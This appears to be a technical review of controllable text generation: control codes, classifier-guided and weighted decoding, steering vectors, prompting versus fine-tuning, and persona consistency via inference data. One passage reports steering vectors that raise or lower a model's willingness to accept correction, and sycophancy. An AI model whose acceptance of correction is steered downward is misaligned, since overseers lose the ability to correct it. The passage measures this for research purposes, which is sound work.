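# Controlling language models with auxiliary data, and testing whether the output follows the control signal

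## Why a high success rate does not show that the signal is obeyed

Controllable text generation means getting a language model to write text with a chosen property, such as a positive tone, a fixed length, a formal register or the voice of a particular character. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, says that the text must meet the stated condition and also stay fluent, helpful and varied. Researchers usually check whether the text meets the condition by counting how often the requested property appears in the output. This is easy to do, but the result is easily misread because the property can appear for reasons unrelated to the request.

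A language model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow; a program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Controlled generation puts two things in front of the output. One is a context x, such as a question, an article or the conversation so far. The other is a control signal c, which specifies the property somebody wants. The output y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ, should then be a sample from

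p(y | x, c) = p(y₁ | x, c) · p(y₂ | y₁, x, c) · … · p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x, c)

The signal c appears in every factor, but the formula doesn't require the output to depend on it. A model for which p(y | x, c) equals p(y | x) for every c is still a valid conditional language model, although c can't control its output.

The *generator* is the language model under control, and an *attribute* is a property of its output that someone can request and check. The *control signal* can be a code word at the front of the input, a persona description or a plain instruction. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), for instance, uses the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question) as the control signal. The signal can also be a steering vector, which is a direction computed from example activations and added at a given strength to the generator's internal state during generation.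 A *controller* is the component, learned or computed, that turns the signal into a change in the generator's output.

*Auxiliary data* is data gathered to build the controller, separate from the generator's main training data. For example, a controller can learn what positive text looks like from ten thousand reviews with star ratings. *Inference data* is a kind of auxiliary data made up of sentence pairs, each labeled as entailment if the second sentence follows from the first, contradiction if it conflicts with the first, and neutral otherwise. "I have two dogs" and "I have never owned a pet" form a contradiction, which a chatbot with a fixed persona should avoid. The name comes from the task of natural language inference, not from "inference" in the sense of running a trained model.

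### Control accuracy and sensitivity

*Control accuracy* is the share of outputs that show the requested attribute. The verdict comes from an *evaluator*, which may be a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. *Sensitivity* is how much the share of outputs with an attribute changes when only the control signal changes. For a signal with two values, and with the same contexts in both terms:

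sensitivity = (share of outputs with the attribute when c asks for it) − (share of outputs with the attribute when c asks for the opposite)

A value of 1 means the signal fully determines the outcome, 0 means it has no effect on the share, and a negative value means the output tends to do the opposite of what the signal specifies.

Suppose a generator writes positive text 90% of the time, whatever the request, and is tested on 90 requests for positive text and 10 for negative. It succeeds on 90% of the positive requests and 10% of the negative ones, so its control accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82%. Its sensitivity, the difference in how often it writes positive text under the two kinds of request, is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

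A change can also raise control accuracy without making the output follow the request more closely. If this generator produced positive text 100% of the time, its control accuracy would rise to 90%, but its sensitivity would still be zero. A generator that gets each kind of request right 82% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, yet its control accuracy on this test set is 82%, the same as that of the original generator, whose output does not depend on the request.

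Lopsided test sets are common. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) points out that many benchmarks draw on past chats or text from the Internet, so they are weighted towards common requests. For example, people often want a text made more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter.

A real model comes close to the invented generator. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) gave Qwen3.5 models of several sizes the same short texts under two instructions, one to report the sentiment and one to report the opposite sentiment. On 3,276 informal texts such as social media comments, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) gave the true label 88.08% of the time when asked for it and 89.00% of the time when asked for the opposite. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 90.24% and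 9.99%. The sensitivity is therefore about −0.01 for the small model and 0.80 for the large one. Yet on a test set with nine ordinary requests for every reversed one, the small model would score about 80% and the large one about 90%, a gap of only ten points despite the large difference in sensitivity. The numbers don't carry over directly to writing tasks, because these models all come from one family and output a label rather than a passage with a sentiment of its own, but a test set made up mostly of ordinary requests would hide a difference in control there in the same way.

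Using equal numbers of positive and negative requests fixes part of the problem. If every context gets both requests, control accuracy is (1 + sensitivity) / 2, and the always-positive generator drops to 50%. But it is essential that every context gets both. Suppose somebody builds a balanced test set by cutting real reviews in half, using the first half as the context and the sentiment of the whole review as the request. Positive requests then come with positive openings, and negative requests with negative ones. A generator that ignores the request and continues in the tone of the opening will score very well, and it will even look responsive, because its output changes with the request. A *swap test* exposes this by generating from the same context under different control signals and comparing the outputs.

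Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, put the distinction in the language of causal inference. An ordinary conditional probability averages over whatever circumstances happen to accompany the attribute in the data. An interventional probability, written with "do", averages over circumstances in their overall proportions, as if someone had set the attribute by hand. With the context as the circumstance that matters:

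p(y | c) = Σₓ p(y | x, c) · p(x | c)

p(y | do(c)) = Σₓ p(y | x, c) · p(x)

Only the last factor differs, and the cheerful openings affect the result through that factor. In Hu and Li's own model, the sum runs over a hidden variable that affects both the attribute and the text, such as the popularity of the restaurant under review. Sensitivity is the difference between two interventional shares, so both must use the same contexts.

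The plain success rate can still be useful. *RealControlBench* (2026) describes the usual evaluation of instruction following as putting an explicit constraint in the prompt and checking whether the output meets it. One of its own constraints requires every letter of the response to be lowercase. Models hardly ever write that way unasked, so a high success rate on that constraint is decent evidence that the request caused the lowercase output. Another constraint is to avoid specified punctuation, and a response that would have contained no semicolons anyway passes a ban on them even if the model ignored it. How much a success rate shows therefore depends on how often the attribute appears when nobody asks for it, which may be most of the time for positive sentiment or politeness.

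Sensitivity can be near zero even when the controller works, because some contexts leave no room for the attribute. It is hard, for example, to answer "what is seven times eight?" in a gloomy way. For each persona, *LLM Persona Unlearning* defines a set of questions that give the model an opportunity to express it. Any test of sensitivity needs a similar choice of contexts, so that a failure caused by the questions is not attributed to the controller.

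### Four ways control fails

- The generator ignores the signal.
- The generator follows the signal only where the context already points the same way.
- The generator follows the signal at the cost of the text, which gets worse or changes in ways nobody requested.
- The generator follows the signal only under the conditions of the auxiliary data.

Training alone can produce the first failure. Hu and Li's model compresses a sentence into a compact representation and learns to rebuild the sentence from that representation plus a label for an attribute such as sentiment. But the sentence already expresses the sentiment, so the representation can carry it too, and the model can then rebuild the sentence without using the label. Hu and Li therefore added further training objectives, one of which rewards the model when flipping the label produces text with the flipped attribute.

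The same signal can also work on one model and have no effect on another. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) describes a librarian persona in the system prompt that conflicts with a model's tendency to help by writing code. One model followed the persona and the other did not, so testing it on only one of them would have revealed little about the other.

Dependence on context is harder to spot, because average sensitivity is then above zero. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) trained models to write news headlines given a code for "short" or "long". In their data, longer articles tend to have longer headlines. A model trained on such data learns to infer headline length partly from the article, so the code works less reliably when it conflicts with what the article suggests.

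Sensitivity does not measure damage to the text. Liang and colleagues' survey gives the example of an answer to a gardening question that is on topic but in broken English: "Tomatoes need sun water good grow." The damage can also be subtler. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to make texts harder to read, without mentioning formality, the texts tended to become more formal as well. Such unrequested changes are called *side effects*. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that side effects generally grow as steering gets stronger, so increasing the strength to raise control accuracy usually makes something else worse.

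*An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) gives an example of how control depends on auxiliary data. Suppose the controller relies on a toxicity classifier trained on posts from an internet forum, where toxic posts contain more grammatical errors. The classifier may partly learn to detect bad grammar. If the controller uses it with a language model that writes only grammatical sentences, it will let toxic text through. An evaluator trained on the same posts could well make the same mistake, and control accuracy would then look excellent despite the toxic text.

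### From control codes to instructions

The question of whether output follows the control signal took its present form with control codes. Earlier systems had used these codes to set the politeness of a translation or the length of a summary, but Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, built a general language model around them. The model had 1.63 billion parameters and was trained on 140 gigabytes of text, with a code at the front of each training sequence to mark its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. With the prompt "A knife", the code for horror produced a scene with a spider and a scream, while the code for reviews produced a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0. Changing the code while keeping the prompt fixed is effectively a swap test, but the few printed examples are not enough to establish a success rate.

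CTRL learned its control codes during training. Methods that came soon after, including PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, instead steered the model during generation, using an attribute classifier or another auxiliary model to influence the choice of tokens. Chai and colleagues note that these methods increase control but reduce fluency.

The problem remains when people use instructions instead of codes, because an instruction is also a control signal. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat a conversation with a model as a control system in the engineering sense, and focus on prompting because it is the main way users steer models. They object that existing methods assume that the desired output is reachable at all, that it is reachable from any starting prompt, and that the output tracks the request. In their tests, whether these assumptions held depended heavily on the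 model and the task. Gemma3-4B, a small model, was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for an even or odd number or a string of a given length, but poorly calibrated when asked for a given level of formality.

Larger models do better, but they show the same weakness when a request conflicts with the way they usually respond. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collects such requests, including code without comments, deliberately wrong answers, and advice with no bullet points or paragraph breaks. The best model tested in September 2025 scored 75.66 out of 100 on the English questions. That figure is dated, since newer models have replaced those tested.

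*MultiVerse* (November 2026) is a benchmark for models that carry out tasks with software tools. In the part that adds behavioural instructions to tasks, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the resulting state and the final response but still broke an instruction. A check on results alone would have passed these attempts. The share does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because *MultiVerse* deliberately added the instructions to tasks that a reference model could otherwise solve. Instructions about what to say and how to format it were among those that models broke most often, and these are the kind of attribute controllers are meant to set.

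Instructions are also the baseline that a purpose-built controller has to beat. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, and no activation steering method got more of the target concept into the text than their prompting baseline without also causing more side effects overall. Steering does have an adjustable strength, which a written instruction lacks.

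## Building a controller from labelled text

Labelled text is auxiliary data in which each passage has a label for some attribute, such as sentiment or toxicity. A developer can use it to train the generator, shift the generator's internal state during generation, or reweight next-token probabilities. The control signal can be weak in any of these designs, often because of the labelled text itself.

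### Control codes in the training text

The most direct design puts the label into the training text. CTRL, the model with codes for horror and reviews, works this way. Keskar and colleagues trained it to minimise

L = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, c)

This is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, with the code c added to the context. The codes came from information that already accompanied the text, so nobody had to label it by hand: the collection it belonged to, the rating of a review, or the web address of a page. A user could then make up a web address containing a date and a subject, and the model would write a matching article.

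Using the code lowers the loss only where it helps the model predict the next token better than it could from the preceding text alone. At the first token, the model has only the code to go on. Three sentences into a review of a kitchen knife, the text is obviously a review, and the code adds almost nothing. Training also pairs each text with a code that matches it, so a CTRL code, like the codes for short and long headlines, should work less reliably when it conflicts with the prompt.

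Another weakness is that a code stands for a source, and a source has many attributes. Five-star Amazon reviews are positive, but they are also about products. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) gave several models the openings of 50 book chapters and asked raters how positive the continuations were and what kind of text they resembled. About 30% of CTRL's continuations resembled Amazon reviews, and they were no more positive with its positive code than with its negative one. Krause and colleagues had also fine-tuned a smaller model on movie reviews, with one code for each sentiment. The sentiment of its text followed the code, but 55% to 65% of its continuations read like movie reviews.

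Codes are also expensive to change. Training CTRL took about two weeks on 256 processor cores, and adding a code afterwards means training again.

### Gradient updates to the hidden state

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) built a controller, PPLM, around a very small attribute classifier, without changing the generator's weights. A list of words is enough to control topic. For sentiment, PPLM uses a single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters, which takes as input the generator's hidden state, the vectors the network computes on the way to a prediction. This classifier can be trained on a modest set of rated movie reviews.

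For every token, PPLM goes through these steps:

1. The generator processes the text so far and stores a record of it, H, which its attention layers consult when they predict the next token.
2. The classifier estimates from this state how probable the attribute a is.
3. The program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to H would raise that probability fastest, and moves H a step that way. It does this 3 to 10 times.
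4. The generator predicts the next token from the altered record.

The update to H is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

where the step size α sets the control strength and γ sets how far the program evens out long and short gradients.

Without constraints, this procedure finds states that score well with the classifier but produce nonsense. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the altered and original predictions. They also drew each token from a blend of the two distributions. In addition, they could generate several samples, discard repetitive ones, and keep the one that the classifier scored highest. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, took the need for so many safeguards as a sign that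 the balance between control and fluency is delicate. Selecting among samples also makes results harder to interpret, since high control accuracy may come largely from the selection and only slightly from the gradient.

The gradient can only carry information that the classifier can extract from the hidden state. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) tested PPLM on completing rhyming couplets, and it succeeded on none of the 154 first lines. Its predictors for metre and rhyme were very poor, and they suspected that this information is hard to extract from the generator's last layer. PPLM is also slow. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.06 for the generator alone.

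### Weighted decoding

Weighted decoding needs no access to the generator's internals. It takes the list of next-token probabilities, multiplies each by a classifier's score for the text with that token added, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. In symbols, the new probability of a token yₜ is proportional to

p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · p(c | y₁ … yₜ)ʷ

The first factor comes from the generator, the second from the classifier, and the exponent w is the control strength. With w = 1, this is Bayes' rule.

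Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", the request is for positive text, and there are three candidates:

| Next word | Generator | Classifier score | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| served | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

At w = 1, the products are 0.18, 0.03 and 0.25, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the probabilities in the table. "Served" is still the most likely word, as it was for the generator. At w = 4, "lovely" is more likely than "served", and at w = 10 the generator's preferences have little effect.

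If the classifier is unsure and gives scores of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, the probabilities at w = 4 are 0.24, 0.31 and 0.44, close to their starting values. The exponent magnifies differences between scores, so if all three scores were equal, no value of w would change the probabilities.

Khalifa and colleagues showed that, among distributions whose texts all meet a yes-or-no requirement, the closest to the original generator in KL divergence is the original distribution restricted to texts that meet the requirement. One way to sample from it is to generate repeatedly and keep only the texts that pass. With perfectly accurate scores, weighted decoding at w = 1 samples from exactly the same distribution, one token at a time. A larger w is therefore a correction for a classifier that is wrong or unsure, but it also gives more weight to the classifier's mistakes. Yang and Klein left w at 1 in their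 own system because changing it departs from Bayes' rule, though most others change it.

The classifier has to score unfinished text. Yang and Klein's FUDGE therefore trains it on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the complete text, so that the classifier learns to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. To save time during generation, FUDGE scores only the generator's 200 most likely next tokens.

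For the couplets, Yang and Klein drew 10 million samples from GPT-2 and trained three separate predictors, for metre, rhyme and sentence endings. The samples contained almost no correct couplets, yet FUDGE met all three requirements for 44% of the first lines. GPT-2 fine-tuned on similar data, with the labels placed before the text, did so for 21%, and plain GPT-2 for none. The signal is likely to be weakest early in a text if the opening is little help in predicting the outcome, because the predictors then give all candidates nearly the same score.

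Krause and colleagues' GeDi gets its scores in a different way. It takes a language model with control codes, much like CTRL but smaller, runs it once under the wanted code c and once under the opposite code c̄, and applies Bayes' rule:

p(c | y₁ … yₜ) = p(c) · p(y₁ … yₜ | c) / [ p(c) · p(y₁ … yₜ | c) + p(c̄) · p(y₁ … yₜ | c̄) ]

In practice, GeDi also adjusts for the length of the text. It scores every token in the vocabulary with two passes, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each of tens of thousands of tokens. The division also removes whatever the two codes have in common. If both come from movie reviews, both make the word "cinematic" more likely, so its score stays neutral. On the 50 book openings, the movie-review models had mostly written reviews when they generated text directly. When they were used to guide GPT-2 XL instead, only 2% to 16% of the output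 read like a movie review.

GeDi depends on the two codes giving different predictions, but the usual training loss doesn't ensure that they do. Krause and colleagues therefore added a second loss, which trains the model to assign a complete text to the right code. In a test with four news topics, a separate classifier judged 61% of texts to be on the requested topic with the usual loss alone, and 74% with both losses.

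Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate models. They fine-tuned an "expert" on text with the wanted attribute and an "anti-expert" on text with the unwanted one. At each step the program adds the difference between their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, to the generator's own:

z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

This is the same as multiplying the generator's probability for each token by (p⁺/p⁻)^α.

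For toxicity, the auxiliary data consisted of about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic and 1.4 million that none had. Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. At least one continuation was toxic for 52% of prompts with GPT-2 Large, 46% with the non-toxic expert alone, and 13% with DExperts. Training on non-toxic comments alone therefore helped only a little, and most of the reduction came from adding the contrast with toxic ones. When Liu and colleagues dropped the expert and contrasted the toxic model with the generator, the figure was 19%, but the text became clearly less fluent. These two models differed in subject and style as well as toxicity, so the contrast isolated toxicity less well.

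The amount of data mattered less than one might expect. With only about 650 comments, DExperts still reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level.

### Amplifying the difference between two codes

The same idea works with a single model and two codes. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, wanted answers that stick to the documents a model has in front of it. They had good answers and needed realistic bad ones. To get them, they switched off 100 of the model's attention heads that copy information from documents, and the model began to make the sort of errors it makes anyway, only more often. They then fine-tuned Llama-2 models on both kinds of answer, with one code for faithful and another for unfaithful. During generation, the logit for each token is

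(1 + α) · logit(yₜ | faithful code) − α · logit(yₜ | unfaithful code)

Rearranged, this is the logit under the faithful code plus α times the difference between the logits under the two codes. If a token is three times as probable under the faithful code as under the other, then at the chosen strength of α = 0.2 it gains a further factor of 3^0.2, or about 1.25. If the two codes give the same logit L for every token, the formula gives (1 + α)L − αL = L, and α has no effect. Before tuning α, it is worth checking how far the logits under the two codes differ on a sample of real contexts.

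With the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on faithful answers alone gave a faithfulness score of 72.98 out of 100. Adding the unfaithful answers and the codes raised it to 80.03, and amplifying the difference raised it to 82.35. Most of the gain therefore came from training on both kinds of answer. Values of α above 0.2 lowered the score again.

Amplification kept the answers closer to the documents, but they left more out. On one of the five question sets, Huang and colleagues measured the share of claims in a reference answer that the model's answer also contained. For the 13-billion-parameter model, amplification reduced this share from 48.13% to 42.84%.

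### What high strength does to the text

In the soup example, a strength of 10 makes "lovely" almost certain. The controller applies the same strength at every later word, whether or not a positive word fits there.

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, found that perplexity rose with control strength for PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and is a rough gauge of lost fluency. In one example, PPLM started from "The potato" and was steered towards the military. At low strength, it wrote about a popular vegetable. At three times that strength, it described the potato as one of the world's first war weapons and then kept repeating the word "war". Just before the text went wrong, the generator's most likely words were all about food and farming, but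 the controller overrode them.

Gu and colleagues' remedy, CAT-PAW, adjusts the control strength at every position. Its simpler version adds up the probabilities that the generator currently gives to words on a list for the attribute, divides the total by a threshold, and multiplies the strength by the result, so control is weaker where such words are unlikely.

CAT-PAW was tested on two openings that make positive text difficult, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". Raising the probability of positive text by ten percentage points increased perplexity by about 14 points with PPLM alone and by about 6 with CAT-PAW added. For FUDGE, CAT-PAW reduced the increase from about 7 points to 2. Two openings are limited evidence, though. The method also has a drawback when the control signal is a topic. Its word list then contains words of the requested topic, so the control is weakest where the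 context is furthest from that topic.

In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) named the problem *attribute collapse*. Fluency drops rapidly once the control strength passes a critical value, which they traced to lopsided word scores. For example, after the text "The painting", a model of positive text gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, while a model of negative text gives them 0.01 and 0.05. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into scores of 0.909 for "good" and 0.375 for "of", even though "The painting good" is ungrammatical.

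Air-Decoding replaces each probability p from the two attribute models with −1/ln(p) before it applies Bayes' rule. That squeezes the values together without changing their order, and the scores become 0.667 and 0.46. Zhong and colleagues then compared methods on GPT-2 medium with 15 short openings, asking for both positive and negative text from each:

| Method | Control accuracy | Perplexity | Fluency, rated by people (1–5) |
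|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 69.06% | 34.89 | 3.56 |
| GeDi | 94.23% | 169.86 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | 94.74% | 51.99 | 3.02 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.82% | 26.66 | 3.96 |

GeDi's row is an example of collapse. Every opening got both requests, so GeDi's accuracy corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.88. Its output therefore followed the control signal closely, but the text was barely readable.

Air-Decoding's results are more convincing than the explanation for them. Zhong and colleagues ran it at a strength of 140. At that strength, even scores as close as 0.667 and 0.46 would multiply the odds of "good" over "of" by more than 10²², so the worked example can't fully explain the method's success. They found that about 10% of the likeliest tokens in the final distribution were also likely under both the generator and the attribute model, compared with 1% without the change, but they list the reason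 as an open question. Even with the change, perplexity kept rising with strength when there were fewer than 500 training texts per attribute, but it stayed stable with more than 1,000.

These results are for GPT-2, and they did not carry over well to a newer, larger model. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, tried Air-Decoding on Mistral-7B. Human raters scored the Air-Decoding text 7.02 out of 10 for positive sentiment, below the 7.26 for the same model with no control, and its fluency was the lowest of all the methods tested on that model.

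### Steering vectors

A steering vector acts on the hidden state, as PPLM does, but the developer computes the change once, in advance, and applies the same change to every text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives the usual formula, for N examples with the attribute and M without it:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ h(yᵢ⁺) − (1/M) Σⱼ h(yⱼ⁻)

Here h(y) is the model's hidden state at one chosen layer when it processes the text y. During generation, the program replaces each hidden state h with h + αv, where α is the control strength. The method needs little data; that study used 50 synthetic examples of each kind. *AutoLexSteer* (September 2026) still describes the difference of means as the standard recipe.

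The quality of the vector depends on how well the two sets of examples match. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. Both versions contain the same question, so its contribution cancels out in the subtraction.

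The effect of the answer letters does not cancel automatically. Panickssery and colleagues found that hidden states always separated by letter, but by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the network. If "A" were usually the answer that shows the behaviour, the vector would partly encode a preference for "A".

*AutoLexSteer* applies the same principle to single words. To steer from "treasury" towards "bank", it builds prompts that ask the model to guess a word from clues. The clues for both words include "money" and "finance" and differ only in words such as "teller" and "bonds".

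Even with well-matched pairs, the method works better for some behaviours than for others. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave to the answer showing each behaviour. For willingness to accept correction, the probability was 0.45 with the vector subtracted, 0.57 without steering, and 0.83 with the vector added. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the corresponding figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly lowered the probability it was meant to raise.

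*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a fixed vector does not account for how much of the behaviour the context already brings out. Suppose one question puts the hidden state at 3 along the direction of the vector and another puts it at −1. Adding 2 moves them to 5 and 1, which are as far apart as before. The multiplier sets the size of the shift, but the resulting level still depends on the context, so the effect of one vector varies between inputs. Raising the multiplier can also reduce the quality of the text. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of multipliers because both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text to be worse at larger values.

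### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

Ashok and Póczos compared weighted decoding with simple, unrefined instructions on ConGenBench, a collection of tasks, using models with 7 billion parameters. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a request to continue the text with positive sentiment scored 8.11 out of 10, against 7.49 for FUDGE and 7.53 for NeuroLogic, a method that completes the text for each candidate token to see where it leads. Prompting also scored higher on topic, excitement and avoiding toxicity. It did badly at controlling word count, with only 12% of outputs meeting a target of exactly five words, and NeuroLogic was usually better at producing a given number of sentences.

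The sentiment scores differ only slightly, partly because Mistral-7B scored 7.26 without any control. Ashok and Póczos never asked for negative text, so their scores don't measure sensitivity.

Labelled collections such as movie reviews rarely resemble the text that a controller has to handle. Ashok and Póczos instead created auxiliary data for a classifier by running the generator on the intended prompts and having a language model label the outputs from a written description of the attribute. This also works for attributes that have no labelled collection, such as the style of a British rapper. The labelling model limits the quality of the labels.

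*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison and more informative about where steering fails. It tested attributes at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broad level asks for enthusiastic text, the middle level asks for celebratory emphasis, and the finest level requires the word "hooray". A language model scored each response from 0 to 4 on the attribute, instruction following and fluency, and Xu and colleagues combined the scores so that a failure on any one pulled down the total.

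On Gemma-2-9B, a difference-of-means vector averaged about 3.0 on the broad attributes, level with prompting. On the finest attributes it averaged 0.1, while prompting stayed at about 3.1. This drop makes sense because the vector adds the same push at every position, which can make a whole passage warmer but is a clumsy way to place a particular word once. A vector that Xu and colleagues trained directly on the example pairs did better on the finest attributes, averaging about 1.9.

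Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the hidden states strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Gu and colleagues had reached a similar diagnosis for weighted decoding four years earlier, finding that much of the damage comes from applying control at the wrong positions. Heyman and Vandeputte trained small models to imitate a prompt by setting the steering strength separately for each token. These beat existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench, a widely used steering benchmark, so the earlier finding that steering can't match prompting may not hold for methods that vary the strength by token.

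Prompting and steering can also work together. In Panickssery and colleagues' test of willingness to accept correction, a system prompt raised the probability of answers showing that willingness from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the steering vector as well raised it to 0.93.

Fine-tuning is harder to compare because neither Ashok and Póczos nor Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the generator, but Huang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to give faithful answers, scored 52.59 on faithfulness. The older Llama-2-7B scored 72.98 after fine-tuning on faithful answers, not far below the 75.87 of a prompted model with 70 billion parameters. The models differ in more than the method, but the gap is large enough to suggest that fine-tuning is worthwhile when a small model follows an instruction poorly.

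Researchers also still compare steering with fine-tuning. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many separate components. They came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, but only after using labelled data to choose the features.

Panickssery and colleagues made the most direct comparison between steering vectors and fine-tuning by fine-tuning Llama 2 on the same multiple-choice questions they had used to build their vectors. The fine-tuned model reached high accuracy on new questions of the same form. For sycophancy, however, fine-tuning had no effect on open-ended answers, while the steering vector still worked.

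## Using inference data to keep a persona consistent

Labels for persona consistency have to cover the persona and the reply together, because a reply such as "I have no kids" can fit one persona and contradict another. A sentiment controller can be trained with labels on reviews alone, since a review is positive or negative on its own.

The persona is usually a list of four or five short first-person facts, which the generator receives along with the conversation. Its replies can still contradict those facts. *BoB* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that says it has no kids even though its persona includes "I've a son".

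Few dialogues are suitable for teaching a model to keep a persona consistent. PersonaChat, the standard English collection, contains 10,981 dialogues between pairs of crowdworkers who each played an assigned persona. By comparison, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, pre-trained a dialogue model on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit, where comments have no assigned personas. Even in PersonaChat, many replies are greetings or questions unrelated to the persona. Inference data is easier to produce in bulk, and it is already labeled to show which sentences agree and which conflict.

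### Labelling pairs by the facts they state

Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, made inference data out of PersonaChat itself. Crowdworkers reduced each of its 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, so that "I have a pet dog" became (I, have_pet, dog). A program then looked at what speakers with that persona sentence said, and gave a line the same triple if it contained the last element, here "dog", or closely resembled the persona sentence. The labels follow from the triples:

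- Two sentences with the same triple form an entailment.
- Two sentences form a contradiction if their triples clash, for example "like" against "dislike", "short" against "tall", or three sisters against four.
- Two sentences are neutral if their facts are independent, such as having a car and having a pet, or if one of them states no fact at all.

One annotated sentence can appear in many pairs, and the training set, Dialogue NLI, has 310,110 pairs. However, the labels are noisy. Three annotators labelled each of the 16,500 test pairs, and for a quarter of the pairs, at most one annotator agreed with the label from the triples. Dialogue NLI also defines "contradiction" more broadly than logic does, to cover any two sentences that the same person is unlikely to say. For example, "I'm a lawyer" contradicts "I'm a doctor", although somebody could be both.

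Welleck and colleagues trained an inference model on these pairs and used it to re-rank the replies of a dialogue system that picks from a list of candidates. A candidate lost points if the model predicted that it contradicted a persona sentence, and a prediction made with full confidence moved the top candidate to tenth place. In tests about what the character has, such as a pet, the share of chosen replies that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. Those tests used the same kind of triples as the training data, which made contradictions easier to detect. When people chatted with the system and marked contradictions, the share fell from 25% to 16%, after an adjustment for strict and lenient annotators. This drop was smaller partly because they also marked contradictions of earlier replies, which the re-ranking didn't check.

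Welleck and colleagues also tried an inference model trained on SNLI, whose sentence pairs are based on image captions. It labelled 46% of the Dialogue NLI test pairs correctly, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label and 57% for a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair. Training on caption pairs evidently transfers poorly to casual conversation, which is a reason to be careful with any controller built from inference data based on a different kind of text.

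### An inference model as a training reward

Re-ranking only helps if the list contains a consistent reply. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, used an inference model to train a generator instead. Their method was reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes a reply, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to write replies that earn high rewards. For a reply y and persona sentences p₁ to pₙ, the consistency reward was

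R = maxᵢ E(y, pᵢ) − maxⱼ C(y, pⱼ)

where E and C are the inference model's confidence in entailment and contradiction. A reply whose strongest entailment scores 0.8 and whose strongest contradiction scores 0.1 earns 0.7. A second reward, for naturalness, came from a classifier that learned to tell human replies from generated ones. The total gave consistency 60% of the weight and naturalness 40%.

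A separate inference model then judged the replies:

| Training | Entailed by persona | Contradicts persona | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 13.2% | 12.1% | 34.5 | 8.2% |
| Naturalness only | 14.0% | 11.3% | 32.3 | 10.8% |
| Consistency only | 17.1% | 7.2% | 41.3 | 5.2% |
| Both | 19.1% | 5.6% | 29.9 | 12.8% |

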